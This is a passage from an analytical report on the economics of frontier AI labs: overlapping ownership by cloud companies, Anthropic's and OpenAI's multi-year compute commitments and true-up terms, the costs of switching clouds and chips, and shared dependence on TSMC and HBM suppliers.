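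The reviews don't settle much, partly because the reviewers took part in the dispute. Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone (2023), in *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature*, conclude that the studies with the most credible methods provide little evidence of harm. Two of the three had worked on the 2022 challenge. Ederer and Tecu are more sympathetic and list studies that found effects in banking, seeds, hospitals and pharmaceuticals, but they call the results contested. Tecu worked on the original airline study. The correction to the frozen shares looks convincing, so the claim that common ownership has no effect on fares is too strong. But an effect of a few per cent that depends on how bankruptcy is treated is not a safe basis for predictions about another industry.

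### Would the same thing happen at the labs?

Tecu lists four ways in which owners could pass on their wish for less competition: votes, managers' pay, private conversations and directors who sit on two boards. Amazon and Google cannot use votes at Anthropic, and pay seems unlikely to work either. A manager with a salary and few shares might be content to compete less hard, but each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns shares worth about $20 billion at the IPO price, and those shares lose value if Claude falls behind.

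Conversations are more plausible, because the partnerships already include consultation and access to commercial information. An investor with information about two labs could also pass some of it on, deliberately or not, which none of the formulas above include. Tecu argues that owners don't need to discuss particular prices, since general reminders about discipline may be enough. The US Department of Justice investigated earnings calls on which investors urged airlines to limit capacity.

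Nobody appears to have tested the theory directly on AI models, and the method used to study airlines would be hard to copy. Researchers could compare airline routes because common ownership varied from route to route. A lab sells the same model at much the same price everywhere, so there are no equivalent markets to compare. The labs' costs, customers and products have also changed as the stakes have grown, which would make the effect of the stakes hard to isolate.

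A lab might charge low prices to keep a new rival out, so falling prices would not prove that the labs were competing hard. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model in which an established lab sells to a company that builds products on its AI model, and a new lab arrives later. The more the company uses the established lab's AI model, the better it gets at adapting it, and the more it would lose by switching. If this learning is strong enough, the established lab does best by charging a low fee early on, so that the customer has too much experience with its AI model to leave when the new lab arrives. If the learning is weak, the established lab charges a high fee and lets the customer go. The paper has no data on actual fees, and its mathematical model does not include common ownership.

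They also describe competition over openness, meaning how much information and access a lab gives the companies that build on its models. Meta let people download the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but withheld the weights of a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, while keeping other models private. Outside technology companies own about a third of OpenAI, while Meta is independent of the other labs. These cases don't fit the idea that overlapping ownership makes labs more closed, although there are only two of them.

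Labs such as Safe Superintelligence, Mistral and DeepSeek have raised billions, so the companies with stakes in the leading labs have clearly not prevented new ones from getting money.

Entrants often have the same shareholders as the labs they hope to beat, and licence-and-hire deals have already ended or reduced the competition from three younger labs. It is hard to know whether common ownership discourages entry, because that depends on how many labs would have started with different investors and how hard they would have competed.

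### Buying several labs as a hedge

A company with its own models may buy shares in rival labs because nobody knows which lab will have the best model in five years. Amazon can't be sure that it will be Nova. Siegler reads the stakes as hedges, but thinks the companies are also responding to each other's deals. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion a few months after Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest large backer, had agreed to invest in Anthropic. Siegler thinks the investors stopped short of control because it would have attracted the attention of regulators.

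However, a hedge doesn't remove the incentive to compete less. In the Gemini example, Google got back $40 when 30 of its customers moved to Claude. That $40 insures investors against Gemini's losses, but it also gives Google less reason to mind losing customers, which is a concern for economists worried about prices. Ederer and Tecu trace this point to two papers from the 1980s. In Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), investors buy shares in competing companies to weaken competition. In Rotemberg (1984), investors only want to spread their risks, but the companies still end up competing less.

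The investors' motives matter less than where their money goes. When a fund buys airline shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller, not to the airline. Amazon, Google and Nvidia mostly bought new shares, so the labs received the cash and spent much of it on computing. Giving OpenAI $50 billion would be a strange way for Amazon to make it compete less hard with Anthropic. Owning parts of several labs may weaken their incentive to compete, but giving a rival lab the means to train better models has a larger and more certain effect.

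The investors also sell to the labs. Gerardi and colleagues make a similar point against the theory of common ownership by fund managers. Vanguard owned about $30 billion of Exxon in early 2022 and nearly $3 billion each of Delta and Southwest, so it would lose money on its airline shares if oil companies raised fuel prices. According to Tecu, a later study by Azar and Vives found that common ownership within the airline industry raised fares, while common ownership across different industries lowered them.

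At the labs, this second effect could easily be the stronger one, particularly for Nvidia. It paid about $40 billion for its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and those shares would gain if both labs charged more. But customers would then use the models less, and the labs would need fewer of Nvidia's accelerators. Nvidia is therefore more likely to want the two labs to undercut each other than to avoid competing on price.

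Amazon's incentives are much harder to judge. If Anthropic and OpenAI cut the prices of Claude and ChatGPT to take customers from each other, Amazon would lose money on its shares and earn more from its data centres. Its published accounts don't show whether the gain would exceed the loss.

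## Long-term cloud contracts

A cloud company's income from a lab depends mostly on contracts signed years in advance. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft by 2036. OpenAI has contracts worth about $688 billion with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic must pay these minimums even if it needs much less computing than it expected. OpenAI's suppliers have not said whether OpenAI has the same obligation.

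### How a compute commitment works

In a compute commitment, the lab agrees to spend a minimum sum over a fixed term, and the supplier agrees to have the capacity ready. Companies often state the capacity in megawatts, because electrical power limits how many accelerators a data centre can run. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity for six years from TensorWave, a specialist cloud company (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). The supplier usually delivers the capacity in blocks, called tranches, and the lab's bill grows as each one comes into use.

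Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon also include a true-up, a payment that covers the shortfall if Anthropic spends less than it promised:

total payment = the larger of the minimum and the cost of the computing used

Anthropic's contract with Google commits it to spend at least $121.3 billion on computing. If it used only $100 billion worth by the end of the contract, it would owe Google the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

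Labs accept these terms to get capacity at a lower price. FTC staff found that Google publicly offered discounts of about 56% on some accelerators for three-year commitments, and that some labs got much larger discounts from their partners than advertised. Expensive short-term rentals turned Anthropic's $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 into a loss in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

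Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a lab loses customers to competitors if it reserves too little capacity and may not earn enough to pay for it if it reserves too much. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

A cloud company wants customers to commit to spending before it builds because it has to pay for land, power and chips long before it can charge for their use. The contract also adds to its backlog, the promised revenue it has not yet earned. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion on 30 September 2026, and Anthropic's minimum commitment was equal to 19% of it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If the backlog also includes all of OpenAI's $138 billion contract, the two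 labs account for 43%.

Smaller suppliers can depend on the labs even more. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Oracle held commitments worth 9.9 times its annual revenue, while Nscale, a young British cloud company, held commitments worth 3,133 times its revenue.

A long-term spending commitment also helps a cloud company decide what to build. One company listed the chance of a large commitment first among its reasons for a partnership, according to documents that FTC staff read. Another described its partner as a "crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs.

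If a lab stops paying, its supplier has a legal claim to the money but may not be able to collect it. The supplier still has the data centre, though. One cloud company told its managers that a default would do limited damage because it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

In 2023, when some developers waited months to rent accelerators, cloud providers could reasonably expect to resell capacity if a lab defaulted. But a leading lab is most likely to default after demand for AI has fallen, when the capacity would be hardest to resell. Bernstein, an investment research firm, thinks the largest clouds face little near-term risk from these contracts. It worries more about specialist suppliers, which borrow at high rates and need a constant supply of tenants, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

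### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic published the main terms of its largest contracts when it filed to go public. The table's rows for the three hyperscalers come from the amended filing of 2 November 2026, and the other two come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Sum | Term | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
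| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | Nov 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn | The same, and it can cancel tranches Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | About $37bn at the full rate | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, extra TPU capacity | Estimated $125bn to $150bn | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery | Unclear |

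The first three sums are minimums that Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage", while the SpaceXAI figure is a maximum. Reports that add them together can be misleading. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) says Anthropic had pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to these four companies, but Anthropic can mostly avoid paying $120.5 billion of that.

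Anthropic rents data-centre capacity with Nvidia accelerators from SpaceXAI under agreements made between May and October 2026. Anthropic expects to have all of the capacity in December, when it will pay about $3.1 billion a month. Over a year, that is more than its average annual payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Payments to those three will probably start below the average and rise as they deliver capacity, so SpaceXAI, which trains a rival model, may well be Anthropic's largest supplier of computing for much of 2027.

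Either company can end the SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice after their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, the last agreement would end around June, and Anthropic would have paid at most $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the headline sum.

SpaceXAI could also give notice, which would leave Anthropic three months to replace a large part of its computing.

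Anthropic's contracts with the hyperscalers have grown quickly. In 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. The current minimum is almost 14 times that. Anthropic announced a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft in November 2025, and the minimum is now 50% higher. The Google minimum rose from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between Anthropic's first filing on 26 October 2026 and the amended one a week later.

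Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totaled $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion, or 8%, is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects about $381 billion more to come due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

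About half of the $900.9 billion is future rent on leases Anthropic had signed that had not started by the end of September. Anthropic can end some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or finance. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives a lower total for Anthropic, $671.5 billion, because it leaves out data-centre leases. Tenants often resell leased space as cloud computing, so including both the lease and the cloud contract could count the same money twice. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of its total as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable.

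Anthropic can afford the first year of its commitments, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the IPO brought in more. Paying for later years will depend on growth. The commitments between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, its third-quarter level, the company would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its current rate.

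Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments, with about $10.8 billion of future purchases under contract at the end of June 2026. About 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back with little or no notice. Anthropic has started offering lower prices to businesses that sign non-cancellable contracts with a minimum spend, which would shift some of the risk to them.

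### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's contract values come from company announcements and its suppliers' filings. AIStockWire puts the total for the first five suppliers in the table at $730.4 billion. The yearly averages are based on Bernstein's observation that the three largest contracts usually run for five to eight years.

| Supplier | Sum | Average per year | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
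| Oracle | About $300bn | $38bn to $60bn | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250bn | $31bn to $50bn | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | $138bn | $17bn to $28bn | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn | Unclear | In part |
| Cerebras | About $20bn | Unclear | In part |
| TensorWave | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

CoreWeave is a cloud company that specialises in AI, and Cerebras designs its own accelerators and rents out computing on them. Bernstein points out that the CoreWeave figure is a ceiling and does not guarantee CoreWeave any revenue. The suppliers' documents don't specify whether OpenAI owes the larger sums if it uses less, so it is unclear how much of the $688 billion with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon is a firm obligation.

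OpenAI's contracts are larger than Anthropic's, but its revenue appears to be smaller. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current sales rate extended over a full year, was approaching $50 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would take about 15 years to earn the $730.4 billion its contracts total. Anthropic, at its own rate, would take about 10 years to earn its total, which is $671.5 billion by AIStockWire's count. The revenue gap is partly due to accounting, since Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI does not.

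Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total and more than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). At that rate it would receive $40 billion a year, which is within the range in the table, though the $10 billion may also include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI has changed its overall spending plans several times. In November 2025, Sam Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which included plans as well as signed contracts. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and a figure of $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

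Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed agreements and estimated that OpenAI would spend $614 billion on them by 2030, well below the $750 billion the Wall Street Journal had reported. Bernstein expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031. It assumes in both estimates that every project goes ahead on time, and warns that construction delays, cancelled projects and changes to hardware orders could reduce or delay the spending.

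Investors have also worried about whether Oracle can pay for the data centres it has promised OpenAI. After raising $20 billion in November 2026, Oracle said that the contract was fully funded and that any report to the contrary would be wrong, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). This presumably means that Oracle has the money to build the data centres, but Oracle can't say whether OpenAI will have the money to rent them.

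### The end of Microsoft's exclusivity

Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider when it first invested in the lab in 2019. The following year it built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, which it described as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed. The companies renewed the arrangement in January 2023, when Microsoft said its cloud, Azure, would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services.

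This benefited Microsoft because OpenAI could not buy computing from anyone else and other cloud providers could not offer OpenAI's models. Relying only on Microsoft became a problem for OpenAI as its computing needs grew faster than Microsoft was willing to add capacity.

In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, so OpenAI could use another supplier only after giving Microsoft the chance to provide the capacity itself. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could then run ChatGPT on any cloud, but API products it developed with other companies still had to run on Azure.

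Malik reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) that by late July Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their agreement again, and Microsoft had given up its remaining exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. The new terms also allow Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026).

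Microsoft still has a stake of about a quarter in OpenAI, a licence to use its models until 2032 and a $250 billion Azure contract. The contract may be worth more to Microsoft than exclusivity was. An exclusive supplier gets all of a customer's spending, but has to find the capacity for it and earns less if the customer shrinks. Oracle and Amazon now pay for much of the rest of the construction for OpenAI. The Azure contract's value depends on its cancellation terms, which Microsoft and OpenAI have not published.

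Anthropic never gave one cloud provider as much control as OpenAI did. It named Amazon its main cloud provider in 2023 while also buying computing from Google, and added Microsoft in November 2025. It spent years building software that assigns its work to different chips and clouds, which Forlini says keeps costs down and makes it less dependent on any single supplier. OpenAI relied on a single main supplier for six years before reaching a similar position.

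### What it costs to leave a cloud

In January 2025, FTC staff were concerned that the partnerships would make it expensive for labs to switch cloud providers. They distinguished contractual costs from the technical work of moving software to different chips. The contract terms they identified were exclusivity and spending commitments, which together could turn a lab into a long-term customer.

Staff also thought that investment made the commitments harder to refuse. A lab that gets money, discounted computing and a spending commitment in one package might accept a longer commitment than it otherwise would, and might have to stay with the cloud company to receive the next investment. Labs had few alternatives because cloud companies were by far their largest source of both funding and computing. Some cloud companies also charge customers egress fees for moving their data out, which could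 matter to a lab with huge stores of training data.

Staff warned about what could happen, but they did not estimate the costs or find a lab that had wanted to leave and couldn't. Their documents ended in September 2024. Spending commitments have since become a bigger concern, while exclusivity has become a much smaller one because OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed with several clouds. The staff report put Anthropic's publicly reported commitments at $4 billion or more to Amazon and $3 billion or more to Google. The combined minimum is now $231.3 billion.

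A minimum spending commitment, unlike an exclusivity clause, changes the price of switching. Suppose Anthropic has promised Google $16.5 billion for the coming year and Amazon offers to do the same work for $12 billion. Anthropic would lose money by accepting, because it would pay Amazon $12 billion and still owe Google $16.5 billion. Up to the minimum, extra computing from Google is effectively free, so a competing cloud would have to charge nothing to match it. Clouds can therefore compete only for the work Anthropic needs beyond its minimums.

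A lab that is growing quickly may not yet have contracts for most of the computing it will need. When Anthropic needs more computing next year, it can ask three hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and several smaller companies for prices, and each knows the others could win the order. OpenAI could not do this while Microsoft was its only supplier.

### Does using several clouds make a lab less dependent?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index can also measure how widely a lab spreads its contracts. OpenAI would have scored 10,000 when it bought only from Microsoft. The five OpenAI contracts that AIStockWire counts now score about 3,230, roughly the same as three suppliers of equal size. If SpaceXAI's contract runs its full length, Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI score about 2,750, the same as 3.6 equal suppliers.

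Using several suppliers protects a lab if one of them fails. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs", since they train models too. A minimum commitment gives some protection against this because the supplier also has to deliver, but the protection is limited if the lab's only remedy is not having to pay. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. If that delayed Anthropic's tranches, Anthropic could cancel them, but it would still have to get the computing from another supplier.

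Separate minimums can also leave a lab paying for computing it does not use, even when a single large minimum would not. Suppose a lab has promised to spend $10 billion with each of two clouds and needs $20 billion of computing, but $14 billion of the work runs better on the first cloud. It pays the first cloud $14 billion and the second $10 billion, of which it uses only $6 billion. With one $20 billion contract, it would not have wasted the other $4 billion. The software Anthropic uses to move work between clouds is valuable partly because it can help the company meet each minimum before a true-up is due.

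The other limit is that all the minimums apply at once. Having several suppliers helps a lab most when one of them fails to deliver. It helps much less when the lab's own sales disappoint, because moving work to another cloud doesn't lower the minimum owed to the first. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the average minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft would take about half of it each year, however Anthropic divided the work among them.

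## Chip supply and what it takes to change chips

A lab can move work between clouds fairly easily if both rent out the same chip. Otherwise, it first has to get its models running well on different hardware, which can take months of specialist work. Amazon and Google rent out accelerators they designed themselves, so a lab that uses those chips has to weigh the work of changing hardware, as well as the minimum payments in its contract, before it switches clouds.

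### The chips each lab uses

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, so a gigawatt would run roughly 730,000 of them. Large chip orders are usually measured in gigawatts, but newer chips use more power and do much more work, so two one-gigawatt orders can provide very different amounts of computing.

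| Lab | Accelerator | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium | Over 1 million chips | In use, March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Further Amazon capacity | Up to 5 GW | Agreed by May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google TPU | 1 GW, then 3.5 to 5 GW | First part due in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nvidia GPUs | Over 220,000 in Colossus 1, plus others | Rented |
| Anthropic | AMD MI450 series | Up to 2 GW | Ordered July 2026 |
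| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs | Unclear | In use |
| OpenAI | AMD GPUs | 6 GW | Large-scale installation from late 2026 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, its own chip with Broadcom | 10 GW | Planned, October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Trainium and Cerebras | Unclear | Rented |
| Google | TPU | Unclear | Trains Gemini |
| Meta | Nvidia, AMD and its own MTIA | 6 GW from AMD | Mixed fleet |

Anthropic has the most varied chip supply. *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (Anthropic, October 2025) described a strategy built on three kinds of chip, and the company has since added AMD. The size of its TPU order is less certain. Anthropic (2026) gave it as five gigawatts in May, while 鲍, in *Anthropic自研芯片落子*, reported about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, on top of one gigawatt due in 2026. The Trainium count and Meta's AMD order come from Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*.

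OpenAI started with Nvidia GPUs and is now adding other chips. By July 2026 it had spent three months running its models on AMD's newest systems, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is for inference, so it would not replace the company's training GPUs.

### What ties a model to a chip

A lab can copy a model's weights to any computer, but the software that runs the model quickly is much harder to move. Running a model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, and engineers have to organise that work around a particular chip.

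Each operation needs a kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator. Accelerators do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from their main memory, so a good kernel cuts the grids of numbers into blocks that fit the chip's fastest memory, and fetches the next block while the chip works on the current one. The best block size on one chip may be wrong on another, and a badly tuned kernel can leave an expensive chip idle much of the time. Tuning kernels by hand takes deep expertise and many rounds of trial and error, according to AMD's *GEAK V3*.

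CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing kernels, comes with libraries of kernels that Nvidia has already tuned. FTC staff noted that CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips, and that Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's. A lab that changes chips has to rewrite any software that controls the chips directly.

Meta uses a mix of Nvidia, AMD and in-house accelerators, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. But Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* that the company had spent years writing code specifically for Nvidia's chips. Their paper on training models with AMD's GPUs has 58 authors, which suggests how many people the work can involve.

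Engineers describe most of a model in a framework such as PyTorch rather than writing it all as kernels, and a compiler translates the description into instructions for the chip. The compiler decides which steps to combine and where to keep intermediate results. TPUs and Trainium do much of their arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of units that pass numbers from one to the next. The array works well only if the numbers arrive in the right order, and labs that use these chips rely heavily on the compiler to arrange this. If the compiler handles a new feature of the model badly, the model may run much more slowly.

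Large models run across many chips at once, so engineers also have to decide how to divide them. Chips within a closely linked group can exchange data much faster than chips in different groups. AMD linked 8 GPUs this way in its MI355X systems and 72 in their successor, the MI455X, according to *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026). A model divided across 72 linked GPUs would have to send much of its traffic over slower links on the older system, so engineers would need to divide it differently, even though both chips come from AMD.

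Memory can require bigger changes. Cerebras makes an accelerator from one very large piece of silicon, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, according to its prospectus. The chip can read that memory extremely quickly, but 44 gigabytes is not much for a large model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in April 2026, has 284 billion weights. At one byte each, they would take seven Cerebras chips to hold, not counting the memory needed for a user's conversation.

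A lab that changes its model's design may have to redo part of the work of supporting each kind of chip it uses. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses three types of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, and divides much of its work among 256 sub-networks. AMD engineers found that each of these choices broke an assumption in Megatron-LM, a standard training program.

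A delay in switching chips can cost a lab more than the engineers who adapt its software. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts recent contracts for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at about $16 million per megawatt per year. At that price, a 100-megawatt cluster costs $1.6 billion a year, or about $133 million for each month it stands idle. A lab can avoid much of this cost by preparing its software on a few chips before the rest arrive. But AMD's MI455X came out about a year after the MI355X, so a lab that took a year to adapt its software to the older chip would be ready just as a better one came out.

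Changing clouds takes time even when the chips stay the same. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found a change to OpenAI's public code labeled "move to azure" from December 2020, 17 months later.

### Labs that run on several kinds of chip

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and says this lets it match each task to the chip that suits it best. Its experience is strong evidence that a large lab can overcome the technical barriers, but it doesn't show that doing so is cheap.

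Microsoft dropped AMD's accelerators after the MI300X in 2023 because of poor software and unreliable memory from Samsung, according to SemiAnalysis' *Can AMD Break the CUDA Moat*. It skipped the next two versions and now plans to install the MI455X. AMD's chips were available throughout, but Microsoft could not use them reliably enough.

AI models have begun to do the work that made switching chips slow. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, described a trial in which one engineer connected Claude to a rack of AMD MI355X chips and told it to get the machine working. During its IPO roadshow in November, Anthropic told investors that Claude Mythos Preview had adapted the prompt processing of one internal model to the MI355X in about three days. The same task had previously taken up to 12 months, according to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing,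 2026). Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels.

This is a very large improvement, but prompt processing is only the stage in which a model reads its input. Writing the answer depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, and training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) describes the result as usable performance, which does not necessarily mean the AMD chips ran as fast as they could.

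Preparation can also make a move to new chips quick. Modular, which sells software for running models on different chips, adapted its product to AMD's MI355 chip in two weeks in 2025. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the speed to the several years Modular had spent building a platform for such moves.

Smaller companies can now buy some of this help. AMD offers instructions that teach coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, how to use its software, according to NAND Research. SemiAnalysis thinks AMD is well placed because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an agent can read and change them. If agents keep getting better at this, CUDA will protect Nvidia less and Neuron will protect Amazon less, since an agent that can write fast kernels for AMD's chips can also help a lab leave Trainium.

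### Designing the investor's chip

Amazon and Microsoft have both developed chips with help from the labs they invested in. Anthropic works with Amazon's Annapurna Labs on Trainium, and OpenAI tested Microsoft's Maia design with its own models. In this kind of co-design, the lab runs its models on the chip, reports what slows them down and suggests changes for the next version.

The cloud company gets a demanding customer to test its chip, and a chip that a leading lab uses is easier to sell to other customers. One participant estimated that co-design had given the cloud company more performance for its money, though the public FTC report omits the figure. Another cloud company wanted to ensure that a major lab was not training its models only on a competitor's chips.

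The lab gets hardware that fits its models, and it can write software for a new chip before the chip arrives. In return, it tells a company that trains competing models what its own future models will need, years before it releases them. FTC staff listed confidential chip co-design among the kinds of sensitive information that partners shared. One company in the study described a risk of cloud partners "cloning" a lab's research.

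The lab also helps improve a product that its competitors can rent. Anthropic helped shape Trainium, and OpenAI now uses it too. Anthropic still benefits from having its needs considered first, and it probably pays less than it would if Amazon's chip weren't an alternative to Nvidia's. But it can't keep the improvements to itself unless its contract restricts what Amazon may sell.

A cloud company also risks designing a chip around one customer's models and then losing the customer, or teaching the customer enough to design its own chip. Amir Salek will lead Anthropic's chip team. He founded Google's custom chip business and led the first seven generations of the TPU, according to 鲍. He left Google in 2022, so Anthropic didn't hire him directly from its investor. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* describes how Anthropic is also using its own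 models in the design work.

A lab that designs its own chip still depends on outside companies. Broadcom worked with OpenAI on its Jalapeño chip and also develops and supplies Google's TPUs. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would rely more on its own Broadcom-made chips, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). OpenAI, Google and Microsoft compete with one another, but all three need Broadcom's engineers to turn their designs into working chips.

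### The manufacturers that all these chips share

A typical accelerator needs a processor made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked to deliver data quickly. TSMC usually does the advanced packaging too, using its CoWoS process.

According to Akimitsu's figures for 2025, TSMC carries out about 90% of advanced packaging, and Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix (about 57% of the market), Samsung and Micron make all the HBM. All three memory makers invested in Anthropic in May 2026.

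| Accelerator | Who makes the processor | Main memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | TSMC | HBM |
| AMD MI455X | TSMC | HBM |
| Google TPU | TSMC | HBM |
| Amazon Trainium | TSMC | HBM |
| Cerebras | TSMC | On the chip |
| Anthropic's planned chip | Samsung, reportedly | Unclear |

A lab that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with TPUs still depends on TSMC and the same three memory companies. If TSMC's packaging lines are full, making an extra TPU may mean making one fewer GPU. In that case, buying from several chip designers gives a lab more than one way to get a share of TSMC's packaging capacity, but does not increase that capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors how much of its capacity depends on a small group of suppliers, mostly in East Asia.

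A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would hurt the labs more than a price rise. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics: if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. If HBM accounts for 20% of an accelerator's cost, a 10% increase in its price would make the accelerator about 2% more expensive, which a lab could easily afford. Without HBM, the accelerator couldn't be made at all.

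Samsung's factories are a partial alternative to TSMC, and Amazon has used Intel as well as TSMC for some of its data-centre chips. Cerebras avoids HBM altogether. None of these alternatives is close to TSMC's scale, and Anthropic would rely on Samsung for both processors and memory if it used Samsung's HBM in its own chip.

### Whether TPUs and Trainium break Nvidia's hold

Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, according to estimates that Akimitsu collected. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, found that Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPU chips. That seems hard to reconcile with Nvidia's share.

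Price may be part of the explanation. Nvidia charges its customers a large profit margin, while Google pays only what its suppliers charge to make TPUs. Suppose a market contains 60 Nvidia chips at $30,000 each and 40 equally powerful TPUs that cost Google $10,000 each. Nvidia would account for 60% of the computing power but 82% of the spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values TPUs at the price Google pays its suppliers, so measures based on spending will understate the importance of custom chips.

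TPUs have reduced Google's need for Nvidia, and Anthropic's million Trainium chips have reduced its need too. Liang (2026) argues in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* that a customer able to use several kinds of chips weakens Nvidia's control over prices. This is plausible because Nvidia has to consider what such a customer would pay for the alternative.

But the alternatives to Nvidia's chips can tie a lab to one cloud provider. A lab that falls out with one supplier of Nvidia GPUs can rent the same chips from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave or others, and its CUDA software will still work. A lab that leaves Amazon loses access to Trainium, so it has to change its chips and its cloud together. Nvidia's chips are expensive and Trainium may be cheaper, but Trainium is available only from Amazon, which also trains a competing model.

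The gap between the two has narrowed for TPUs. Epoch AI (2026) noted in April that Broadcom planned to sell them directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, so a lab no longer has to run every TPU in Google's cloud. Google still decides how the next TPU is designed, and labs still need software written for TPUs. AMD's GPUs may offer more freedom than either, because AMD sells them to many clouds and doesn't rent out computing on the scale of a hyperscaler.

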